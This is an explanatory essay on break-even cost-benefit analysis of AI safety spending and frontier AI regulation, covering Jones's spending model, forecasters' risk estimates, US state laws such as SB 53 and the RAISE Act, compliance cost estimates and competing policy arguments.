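Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety breaks even if it lowers each American's yearly chance of being killed by AI by one in about 11,600. Over ten years, ignoring discounting, the reductions must total 0.086 percentage points.

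The $86,000 figure for GDP per person may already be low. Gilson also puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion, or about $910 for each of roughly 340 million people, which raises the threshold to 0.0091 percentage points a year. Combining this with the Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, lowers the threshold to 0.0064 points, so the updates don't change the result much.

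Jones supports the rule by comparing AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic as people and businesses cut back their activity. Jones suggests that a similar effort could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade. At $10 million per life, losing 4% of GDP for a year must prevent about 115,000 American deaths to break even. Jones puts the death toll at 1.3 million, so the effort had to save about one person for every eleven who died.

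He gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. An earlier paper he wrote with two colleagues found that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%. The comparison also doesn't account for effectiveness. People who stayed at home knew roughly how that would protect them, but nobody knows how much protection an extra billion dollars of AI research would buy.

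### The steps of the model

Jones's formal model deals with effectiveness directly. A single extinction risk comes due after a "time of perils", which lasts ten years in the baseline case. Until then, people can consume their income or spend some of it on reducing the risk. With slightly different notation, his formula is

remaining risk = p × [(1 − m) + m × (1 − k)ᶻ]

Here p is the risk if nobody spends anything, and m is the share of that risk that spending could remove. Total spending is z, measured in years of GDP, and k is the share of the remaining removable risk that each year of GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, p is 1%, and m and k are both one half. The first year of GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, the second to 0.625% and the third to about 0.56%, so each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

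The optimal budget is the level at which the risk reduction from the last dollar spent is worth as much to people as the consumption they give up for it. If even the first dollar isn't worth spending, the optimal budget is zero.

Jones finds an optimum of 15.8% of GDP each year in the baseline case. He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Optimal share of GDP each year |
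|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Twenty years until the risk comes due | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

He also ran ten million simulations with random values for the main inputs, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Allowing risks of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7% and lowered the share of simulations where spending nothing was optimal to about 13%. By his formula, spending nothing would be optimal if the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending were only a fifth as effective.

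### Checking the model against the rule

The model's large numbers conflict with Jones's own rule of thumb. In the baseline case, money can remove at most half of a 1% risk. At $10 million per life, removing that half is worth $50,000 per person, or $5,000 a year for ten years, which is 5.8% of GDP per head. It therefore can't be worth paying 15.8% of GDP for ten years to remove only two-thirds of that half.

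In the March 2025 draft, Jones appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. In the baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years totals 1.58 years of GDP, and his figure for the remaining risk, 0.67%, is correct for that total. But his condition for the optimum includes only one year of the lost consumption instead of ten.

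Charging for all ten years of spending reduces the best budget to zero in the baseline case, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents of benefit. With the same effectiveness, the first dollar breaks even only when the baseline risk reaches about 2.4% over the decade. Each of Jones's optimal shares now requires a risk ten times as high as the one he paired it with: 8.3% of GDP is optimal at a risk of 5%, 15.8% at 10% and 23.2% at 20%. A rough recalculation of the simulations suggests that the best budget would be zero in about five out of six, or in about half when the risk can be as high as 10%.

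In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones keeps the draft's main claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios. The rule of thumb passes this check because it spreads the value of safety over the years of spending, but the claim that 1% of GDP is usually worth spending fails at a 1% risk unless the spending works better than Jones assumes or the benefit includes more than the lives of people now alive. Counting one future generation by his method triples the benefit and raises the return on the first dollar to about $1.27.

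### Paying to remove the risk entirely

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, instead calculate what share of consumption people would give up every year, for ever, to be certain that an AI takeover of most important decisions turns out well. ("P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similarly final.) They assume that the takeover will happen. With 30% economic growth afterwards and a 3% discount rate, they find that people would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

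That sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30% a year would return people to their original consumption in about seven years. The number depends mostly on how good Growiec and Prettner assume the lost future would be. With 5% growth, their table gives 71%.

The price also assumes complete success. Their formula implies that giving up 1% of consumption a year breaks even if it lowers the one-off chance of extinction by about 0.05 percentage points. This is close to the 0.086 points from Jones's rule, although the two methods have little in common. Neither calculation provides evidence that spending would achieve such a reduction.

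The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the total risk from AI at less than 0.01%. At a risk of 0.01%, Growiec and Prettner's formula implies that society should pay about 0.2% of consumption to avoid it, which for the United States would still be tens of billions of dollars a year. Growiec and Prettner overstate their case when they write that society should pay at least 10% even at LeCun's estimate, because 10% is what people would pay once an AI takeover has happened. In the example they use to illustrate a risk of about that size, which relies on their own numbers, the chance of a takeover is only 1%.

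### What forecasters expect

A break-even threshold is useful only when compared with an estimate of the danger. For the most recent large survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts it at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

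The 2022 tournament mentioned earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, is now mainly of historical interest, but it allows a comparison between experts and superforecasters, who have strong track records. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38% and, Rose Hadshar reports, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%. The experts' figures were 3% and 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate and that both had underestimated AI progress. Their underestimate is a reason to take the rapid scenario seriously, although being right about the near term is weak evidence of being right about extinction.

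The table below spreads each forecast evenly over its period and compares it with the reduction in risk that spending 1% of GDP must achieve in ten years to break even, which is 0.086 percentage points. This threshold assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone. If it would kill only a tenth of the population, the required reduction is ten times as large.

| Forecast | Risk per decade | Share to remove if everyone dies | Share to remove if a tenth die |
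|---|---|---|---|
| Experts 2026, rapid progress (5% by 2050) | 2.1% | 4% | 42% |
| Experts 2026, slow progress (1% by 2050) | 0.41% | 21% | Cannot break even |
| Experts 2022, catastrophe (12% by 2100) | 1.6% | 5% | 53% |
| Superforecasters 2022, catastrophe (2.13% by 2100) | 0.27% | 31% | Cannot break even |
| Experts 2022, extinction (3% by 2100) | 0.39% | 22% | – |
| Superforecasters 2022, extinction (0.38% by 2100) | 0.05% | Cannot break even | – |

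So spending 1% of GDP on AI safety does not clearly break even. On the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, it would fall short even if it removed the whole risk. On the experts' estimate for rapid progress, it would have to remove between 4% and 40% of the risk to break even, depending on how many people a catastrophe would kill.

Other groups give very different numbers. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points of that from AI. They warn that its users have a reason to give optimistic forecasts, since they can't collect points if humanity dies out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5% and the mean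 was 16.2%. Before the Harvard event began, its audience gave a median answer between 40% and 60%, but people who attend a talk about extinction are not a random sample.

### Current spending

The world spends far less than any of these studies would allow. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a 2025 forum post by the pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist, puts global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) Growiec and Prettner cite about $50 million for 2020. Such totals depend on what counts, because companies do much of the work themselves. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years.

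Even if the United States paid the whole $100 million and counted only American lives, the break-even reduction in risk would be very small. At $10 million each, 340 million lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the spending would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by one in 34 million. That is about 0.06% of the risk on the superforecasters' 2022 estimate, or 0.6% if the true budget is ten times as large.

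Preventing less extreme accidents could also justify spending of this size. The experts surveyed in 2026 see a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters see a 70% chance. A budget of $100 million a year breaks even if it prevents one $100 billion event every thousand years. But an event that kills 50 people and does little other damage costs only about $500 million, so the budget would have to prevent one every five years. A budget of 1% of GDP would have to prevent three $100 billion events every year, so only much larger catastrophes can justify it.

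A sceptic about extinction can reasonably reject spending 1% of GDP, or $310 billion a year, and still think that the current $100 million is too little. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", but said he could not give the exact figure. The break-even calculations support him if a few hundred million dollars can reduce the risk even very slightly.

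### What an extra dollar achieves

The weakest input in all of these studies is the estimate of how much risk the money removes. Jones's simulations draw the effectiveness of spending evenly from a range that runs from almost zero to almost complete. This represents the uncertainty honestly, but the result depends on the range he chose. He told Gilson that the cases with no spending are those in which the risk is negligible or the efforts would be ineffective.

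The two main studies disagree about effectiveness by a factor of more than 20. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points for the same money, and their preferred estimate is 0.5. Their package covers three dangers, and the baseline risk is larger, but these differences explain only a small part of the gap. Both studies recommend much more spending, but the package would not be worth its cost under Shulman and Thornley's method if it were only as effective as Jones's baseline assumptions imply.

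The shape of Jones's curve also matters. It is almost straight at low spending, so the first billion dollars removes hardly more risk than the hundredth. In practice, a small budget might go to a few unusually good projects, and a single test that reveals a dangerous flaw before a company releases a model could reduce risk more than years of routine research. A sudden large increase in spending would face a shortage of researchers. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022. At $1 million per researcher, $310 billion a year would pay for 310,000. Some of the money could buy computing power instead, but the last billion would be unlikely to achieve as much as the first.

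Expert opinion gives some support for large effects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports 272 experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe from 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, first with business as usual and then with "pragmatic mitigations". The average estimate for dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% with mitigations. For AI that pursues goals in conflict with human goals, it fell by eight percentage points to 9%.

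These reductions are a hundred times larger than those needed to justify spending 1% of GDP, but they measure something different. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage. Lowering the probability of a catastrophe by ten percentage points over five years is worth $2 billion a year if the catastrophe would cause $100 billion of damage, or $200 billion a year if it would kill a million people, at $10 million per death. The study also deliberately left the mitigations vague and did not estimate their cost, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the drop may be partly due to high estimates having more room to fall.

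*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research during 18 months of very rapid progress. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received in that period. The chance that humans permanently lose control of AI falls from 75% to 51% in a dangerous scenario, and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. If these estimates are even roughly right, the research is worth far more than the lost services. But the model assumes that safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger, and Gan describes his numbers as a conditional scenario based on judgments about risk.

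Gan notes that regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, and that even genuine safety research can speed up AI progress. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful and could bring forward more dangerous systems. If a programme removes 0.10 points of risk through better safety and adds 0.04 through faster progress, only the net reduction of 0.06 counts towards the threshold. That would still be enough under Jones's rule for a budget of 0.5% of GDP over ten years, but not for 1%.

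A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post also objected that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, while Jones's rule uses $10 million, 2,000 times as much. With $100 million, such charities could save 20,000 people. The same amount spent on AI safety would save as many people on average if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by one in 400,000, counting all eight billion people and not only Americans. Spending of $310 billion a year would have to lower it by about 0.8 percentage points, assuming the charities could spend that much and still save lives at the same price, which they almost certainly couldn't. Impatient_Longtermist agreed but replied that Jones was addressing governments, which routinely pay up to $10 million to save a citizen's life and rarely compare this with health programmes abroad.

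To reduce risk, safety research also has to change what companies do. Jones describes AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each one expects the others to carry on and so sees no point in slowing down. Under that pressure, a company may ignore a safety method that would delay its work or drive away customers. The public money spent on developing the method would then do very little to reduce risk, unless a law or a regulator made companies use it. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

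## Rules for frontier AI developers

Safety research reduces risk only if AI companies use it. Several governments now require developers of frontier AI, the most powerful general-purpose models, to show how they manage the most serious risks. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such laws.

California's law, SB 53, mostly requires disclosure. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. In its analysis of the September 2025 text, the California Legislature (2025) describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

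New York's lawmakers copied California's definition when they amended the RAISE Act, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Enforcement starts in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident much more broadly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU definition includes a single death, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights.

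### What governments have estimated

In a break-even calculation, the cost of an AI safety rule includes what developers and the government spend, and what everyone else loses if new products arrive late or not at all. Official bodies have estimated parts of this spending and very little else.

No official body appears to have published a break-even table for catastrophic risk from AI. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a 2022 working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins observed that no public regulatory cost-benefit assessment had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned or hostile general AI. The documents on later laws don't include such a calculation either.

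The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated that SB 53 would cost the state's Department of Justice about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. It also listed $2.5 million for planning a public computing cluster, which is not a safety measure. Amendments later moved much of the work to the Office of Emergency Services, at a cost in the low millions of dollars a year. As a fiscal committee, it had to examine costs to the state budget, and it didn't estimate developers' costs or the bill's benefits.

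Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on the most powerful models and computing clusters. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the bureau expected 5,000 hours of paperwork a year across up to 15 companies but didn't convert the hours into dollars. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* could not measure how compliance costs would affect firms that use AI, and left the effects on productivity for later work.

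Congress may eventually give a federal agency a reason to do the full calculation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If any of the three became law, the department would normally have to analyse the costs and benefits of its significant rules under Circular A-4. But earlier bills have stalled, and none of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

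### A rule costing $500 million a year

Suppose that a rule costs $500 million a year, counting everything that developers, the government and the public give up because of it. Dividing this by the loss gives the break-even reduction for three very different harms:

- For a harm of $1 billion, the rule must lower the yearly probability by 50 percentage points, which means preventing one such harm every two years.
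- For a harm of $1 trillion, it must lower the yearly probability by 0.05 points, or one in 2,000.
- For the death of everyone in the United States, it must lower the yearly probability by about one in 7 million, if 340 million lives are worth $10 million each.

The first harm equals the damage threshold in the state laws, so a rule that costs $500 million a year is hard to justify if it prevents only incidents that barely count as catastrophic. It is even harder to justify if those incidents barely pass the other threshold, 50 deaths. At $10 million per death, 50 deaths are a loss of $500 million, so the rule would have to prevent one such incident every year to break even.

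The two thresholds matched in an earlier version of SB 53, which set the first at 100 people killed or seriously injured (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). At $10 million per death, 100 deaths equal the second threshold of $1 billion. By lowering the number to 50, legislators implicitly valued each death at $20 million, perhaps unintentionally. Using that value would halve the break-even reduction for any harm that consists of deaths.

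A threshold is the smallest harm that counts, and the average could be far larger. If 99 out of 100 qualifying incidents cost $1 billion and the other costs $1 trillion, the average loss is about $11 billion. The rule would then break even by preventing one incident every 22 years, provided it works as well against the extreme case as against the others.

A rule may also reduce several dangers at once. If r is the fall in the yearly probability of each harm and L is the loss from it, the rule breaks even when

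r₁L₁ + r₂L₂ + r₃L₃ + … = C

For example, the rule could lower the yearly chance of the $1 billion harm by 10 percentage points (worth $100 million), the $1 trillion harm by 0.02 percentage points (worth $200 million) and the death of everyone in the country by one in 17 million (worth $200 million). Together, these reductions are worth as much as the rule costs.

### Published cost estimates

Even critics' estimates of what developers would pay are far below $500 million a year. The Commerce Department estimated 5,000 hours for the whole industry, which would cost about $500,000 at $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California regulatory assessment. Trade groups called the 5,000 hours a serious underestimate. Rinehart also cites a figure of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments business. At the upper end, 15 companies would pay about $12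 million a year.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart 2025), the same critic used chatbots to estimate how much work an earlier, stricter version of the RAISE Act would require. The estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours per company in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At the lawyers' wage, the first year would cost each company at most about $283,000. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and Rinehart called his own earlier estimates of this kind "heroic".

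The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a more detailed estimate of the cost of complying with a draft of the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, plus outside evaluations and documentation. The total ranges from about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations (1.34% of the investment in the model) to €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶ (0.07%). If 15 companies each released four of the larger models a year, together they would pay about €85 million a year, or roughly $100 million.

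These figures suggest two alternatives to the assumed $500 million. A reporting rule might cost $20 million a year, including several million for the government to run it. A rule that also requires a thorough evaluation of every model might cost $100 million. The break-even reductions per year are then:

| Yearly cost | 50 deaths | $1 billion in damage | $1 trillion in damage | Everyone in the US dies |
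|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 4 points | 2 points | 0.002 points | 1 in 170 million |
| $100 million | 20 points | 10 points | 0.01 points | 1 in 34 million |
| $500 million | 100 points | 50 points | 0.05 points | 1 in 7 million |

If the rule costs $20 million a year, it breaks even by preventing one $1 billion incident every 50 years. That is much easier to defend than a claim that it would prevent one every two years, and it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of extinction.

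Costs grow quickly when a law covers many more businesses. California's new privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions could apply to as many as 52,326 companies. Official estimates put the first-year cost at $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for automated decisions, with much lower costs in later years. Rinehart puts the ten-year costs at $4 billion to $7 billion and $18 billion to $28 billion, respectively. But adding up the official figures at his 2% discount rate gives about $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion and $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion, so his totals appear to be ten times too high. The corrected totals still average a few hundred million dollars a year, which makes $500 million a plausible cost for a broad AI law, but not for one that covers 15 developers.

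### Paying for what companies already do

A break-even analysis should count only the costs and benefits that the rule adds. Anthropic, an AI developer that supported SB 53, told the legislature that the bill would formalise practices that it and many competitors already follow. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, also expected that most AI companies would have to change little. If companies already follow most of the required practices, the laws add less cost, but they also reduce risk by less than the practices themselves do.

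Much of the benefit may come from preventing companies from abandoning those practices later. Anthropic warned that without the law, competition could give developers a growing reason to cut back on safety and disclosure. If the practices lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and there is a 2% chance that companies would drop them without the law, the law's expected reduction is 0.002 points. This is the break-even reduction for a $20 million rule. If the chance of dropping them were 20%, the benefit would be ten times the cost.

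The benefit also depends on which developers the law covers. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates that only three models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and concludes that the California and New York laws would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic evidently expected SB 53 to apply to it too. Business groups objected that the revenue threshold exempts small companies with powerful models, and pointed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If exempt developers account for 40% of the risk, the law can remove at most 60% of it.

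Legislators could also use the method to decide on a single provision. California and New York considered mandatory outside audits but dropped them after industry opposition, while Illinois kept them. The Future Society estimated that an external evaluation would cost about €410,000 for the largest models. If an annual audit cost the same, auditing 15 companies would cost roughly $7 million a year and would break even if it prevented one $1 billion incident every 140 years. Audits of today's models may well cost more, but even at ten times the price, they would break even if they prevented one such incident every 14 years.

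### The cost of delayed innovation

The largest cost of an AI rule may be one that no compliance estimate includes. A rule that keeps a useful model off the market, or makes it arrive late, costs its users whatever they would have gained from it. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, examines such losses from the hundreds of AI bills that state and local lawmakers proposed in two years. They are very hard to measure, but an analyst can calculate how large they could be before the rule fails:

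largest acceptable hidden cost = (r × L) − C

Here C is only the cost that the analyst can measure. To translate the answer into a delay, suppose that each year's new models are worth an extra $100 billion a year to Americans. This number is purely illustrative. Each day of delay then costs about $270 million. For a rule with $100 million of measured costs, the limits are:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Value of the reduction | Largest hidden cost | Equivalent delay |
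|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, $1 billion harm | $100 million | None | None |
| 0.1 points, $1 trillion harm | $1 billion | $900 million | 3 days |
| 1 point, $1 trillion harm | $10 billion | $9.9 billion | 36 days |
| 1 in 1 million, everyone in the US dies | $3.4 billion | $3.3 billion | 12 days |
| 1 in 100,000, everyone in the US dies | $34 billion | $33.9 billion | 124 days |

A few days of delay could therefore cost more than all the paperwork. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid most of this cost because developers can publish the required report on the day they release a model. Delay would be harder to avoid under an approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's. If approval delayed each year's models by two months, the delay would cost about $16 billion. To justify that cost, the rule would have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 1.6 percentage points, or the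 yearly chance of everyone in the country dying by about one in 200,000. It might do so, because a regulator that can block a dangerous model has far more power than one that only receives reports.

Rules can also reduce competition, because much of the cost is the same for a small model as for a large one. The Future Society estimates that compliance takes a share of investment nearly 20 times higher for the smallest models than for the largest. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Lawfare that the burden is minimal relative to revenue for companies such as Google and OpenAI. The $500 million revenue threshold protects small firms from most of these costs. Even $815,500 a year would be 0.16% of revenue for a company just above the threshold.

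Compliance costs may also fall. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI will increasingly do compliance work, which will change the cost-benefit analysis of AI rules. Legislators could write a rule that takes effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Automation would lower C but would not shorten delays caused by waiting for an official's decision.

### The opponents' case

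Many opponents doubt that these rules would prevent any catastrophes. Rinehart argues that the main obstacle to building a chemical or biological weapon is getting dangerous materials, so controls on AI models target the wrong thing. Developers are also moving towards safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and monitoring, and he thinks the law has already fallen behind this change. If he is right, the rules could reduce risk too little for even a cheap one to break even. But his argument mainly concerns weapons, and the state laws also cover cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by AI with little human involvement, and loss of control.

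Others object to precaution in general. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that restricting AI because of speculative harms would sacrifice large economic and social benefits. The law professor John McGinnis argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that attempts to prohibit AI would fail because other countries would keep developing it, and that governments should instead support the development of safe AI.

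A rule should be judged by its net reduction in risk, as with counterterrorism measures that lead terrorists to switch targets. Suppose a rule lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.10 percentage points among the developers it covers, but less careful developers abroad add 0.06 points. The net reduction of 0.04 points lowers expected losses by $400 million a year, which justifies a rule costing $100 million a year but not one costing $500 million. Strict rules face a higher break-even threshold, and they may also have a smaller net effect because they are more likely to drive work abroad.

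Critics of SB 53 also said that there was too little evidence to justify regulation. In response, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report warns that acting early may turn out to be unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI's abilities suddenly improve. Incident reports required by a disclosure law are also evidence, and a state that waits without requiring them may know little more in five years than it does now.

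### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing AI policy on extinction forecasts. They consider the forecasts unreliable, and they also argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing models openly, for example, it has to justify this to everyone who would have benefited from those models.

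Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help on balance even if the extinction risk were negligible. Break-even analysis is a good way to find such policies. For example, a reporting rule that costs $20 million a year breaks even if it prevents one $1 billion incident every 50 years, and people who consider extinction by AI absurd can still believe that it will.

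The method is less persuasive for expensive restrictions. Suppose that limits on open models would cost $10 billion a year in lost uses. To break even, they would have to prevent ten $1 billion incidents a year, lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, or lower the yearly chance of everyone in the country dying by one in 340,000. The first seems very unlikely, so the case for the limits depends on the rare catastrophes that people disagree about most.

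Even an optimist's estimate of the risk can be used as a bound. When the head of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist for putting the risk of doom at only 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was about a thousand times more than they would call optimistic. They were not estimating the risk, but their remark implies that an optimist's figure would be around 0.015%, which is one in 500,000 a year when spread over 75 years. If only American lives are counted, the $20 million rule would break even by removing just 0.3% of that risk, and the $500 million rule by removing about 7%. Eliminating the risk entirely would not be enough for the $10 billion restriction to break even.

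So optimists and pessimists could agree on the cheap rule without agreeing on the risk. They would still have to agree that the rule removes at least 0.3% of the risk, and a bound on the size of the risk doesn't establish how much of it a law would remove. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Anyone who shares that view expects the restriction to do more harm than good, so it can't meet any break-even threshold, however low. Break-even analysis can't settle this disagreement because there is no minimum effect that both sides accept.

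A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. They answer in a footnote to the essay that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. The break-even formula doesn't include such a burden, but a government could add one by requiring benefits of, say, three times the cost. The $500 million rule would then have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.15 percentage points instead of 0.05.

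Another reader argued that forecasts of doom are useless for policy because they have no clear baseline. Companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them, so a world with advanced AI and no safety work is unrealistic. Break-even probabilities depend on the baseline, so this is a good reason to be careful with them. It matters less for the break-even reduction, which compares risk with the rule to risk without it, when companies would still do the safety work they chose to do. But someone has to estimate that difference, which a forecast of the total risk doesn't provide.

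### Proposals for federal agencies

Phillips-Robins takes nearly the opposite view to Narayanan and Kapoor. He argues that policymakers cannot avoid probabilities, because any decision about a risk, including doing nothing, implies a probability. He acknowledges that biases distort probability estimates, but points out that they also distort rules of thumb, and concludes that officials should try to make better estimates.

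Even if he is right, the public need not accept the officials' estimate as a reason to restrict what people do. This was Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. Phillips-Robins's proposals partly answer it, because they would make agencies publish their reasons.

He proposes three changes. The first would amend Circular A-4 to tell agencies to assess catastrophic risks with both quantified cost-benefit analysis and a detailed qualitative argument. The second, a set of non-binding principles, would encourage all agencies to keep a register of the catastrophic risks in their field and not to dismiss a risk only because its probability falls below an arbitrary cut-off. The third is an executive order requiring each relevant agency to send the White House an annual plan with experts' estimates of the probability and size of each threat, the uncertainty in those estimates, and proposals for reducing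 the risk.

Phillips-Robins wants the argument in words because expected values can mislead when they depend on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. For example, supporters of almost any safety rule could claim that it meets the one-in-7-million threshold for the death of every American, and nobody could test the claim. He adds that a huge estimated benefit is often a sign of a mistake, so officials should give such an estimate less weight and rely more on what they know about similar policies. To make a useful argument for an AI rule, officials would explain which dangerous decision a developer might otherwise make, how the rule would change it, and who would notice if the developer broke the rule.

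Phillips-Robins prefers this combination to the precautionary principle, which calls for action against grave threats even when their probability is unknown. He objects that the principle doesn't tell officials which precautions to take or how much to spend on them. AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity, so either building it or banning it could be reckless. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the principle already obliges states under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. A state that accepted this argument would still have to choose between the $20 million rule and the $500 million one.

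Better analysis has little effect if no agency proposes a rule to analyse. In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI, Livermore (2022) points out that the White House regulatory office, OIRA, examines rules after agencies have decided to write them. Nobody applies the same test to decisions not to act, although inaction is the more likely way for a government to make a catastrophe worse. He proposes that OIRA lead a regular review of catastrophic risks, open to public comment, to find worthwhile measures that no agency has proposed. As a precedent, OIRA sent "prompt letters" under President George W. Bush, urging agencies to consider rules that seemed worth their cost. Livermore warns that OIRA is already overstretched and would need more money for the review.

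Neither proposal explains where an agency would get a bound that outsiders could accept. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, suggest asking insurance underwriters. They argue that besides lacking probabilities for AI disasters, nobody can yet list the disasters themselves. In their scheme, one group writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how likely each one is and what it would cost. The groups repeat the exercise regularly to expand the list and improve the estimates.

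The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. An agency could collect such estimates for AI, ask the underwriters how much a proposed rule would lower the probability of each scenario, and add up the benefits with the formula for several harms. The total would leave out any disaster that nobody had imagined, but critics would have specific scenarios and numbers to challenge, which a single forecast of catastrophe doesn't give them.

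## Whether to build or delay advanced AI

The new state laws leave companies free to keep building more powerful AI. A government could also ask whether anyone should build it at all, or how soon. Never building it might mean giving up very fast economic growth and cures for most diseases. For this decision, the break-even risk is the highest risk of extinction at which building advanced AI is still better than never building it.

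Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, written before his model of safety spending, compares two futures. In the first, nobody builds advanced AI, and people's well-being adds up over time to W₀. In the second, AI kills everyone at once with probability δ and otherwise produces a total of W₁. Extinction counts as zero, so AI is worth building if

(1 − δ) × W₁ > W₀

The two sides are equal at

break-even risk = 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

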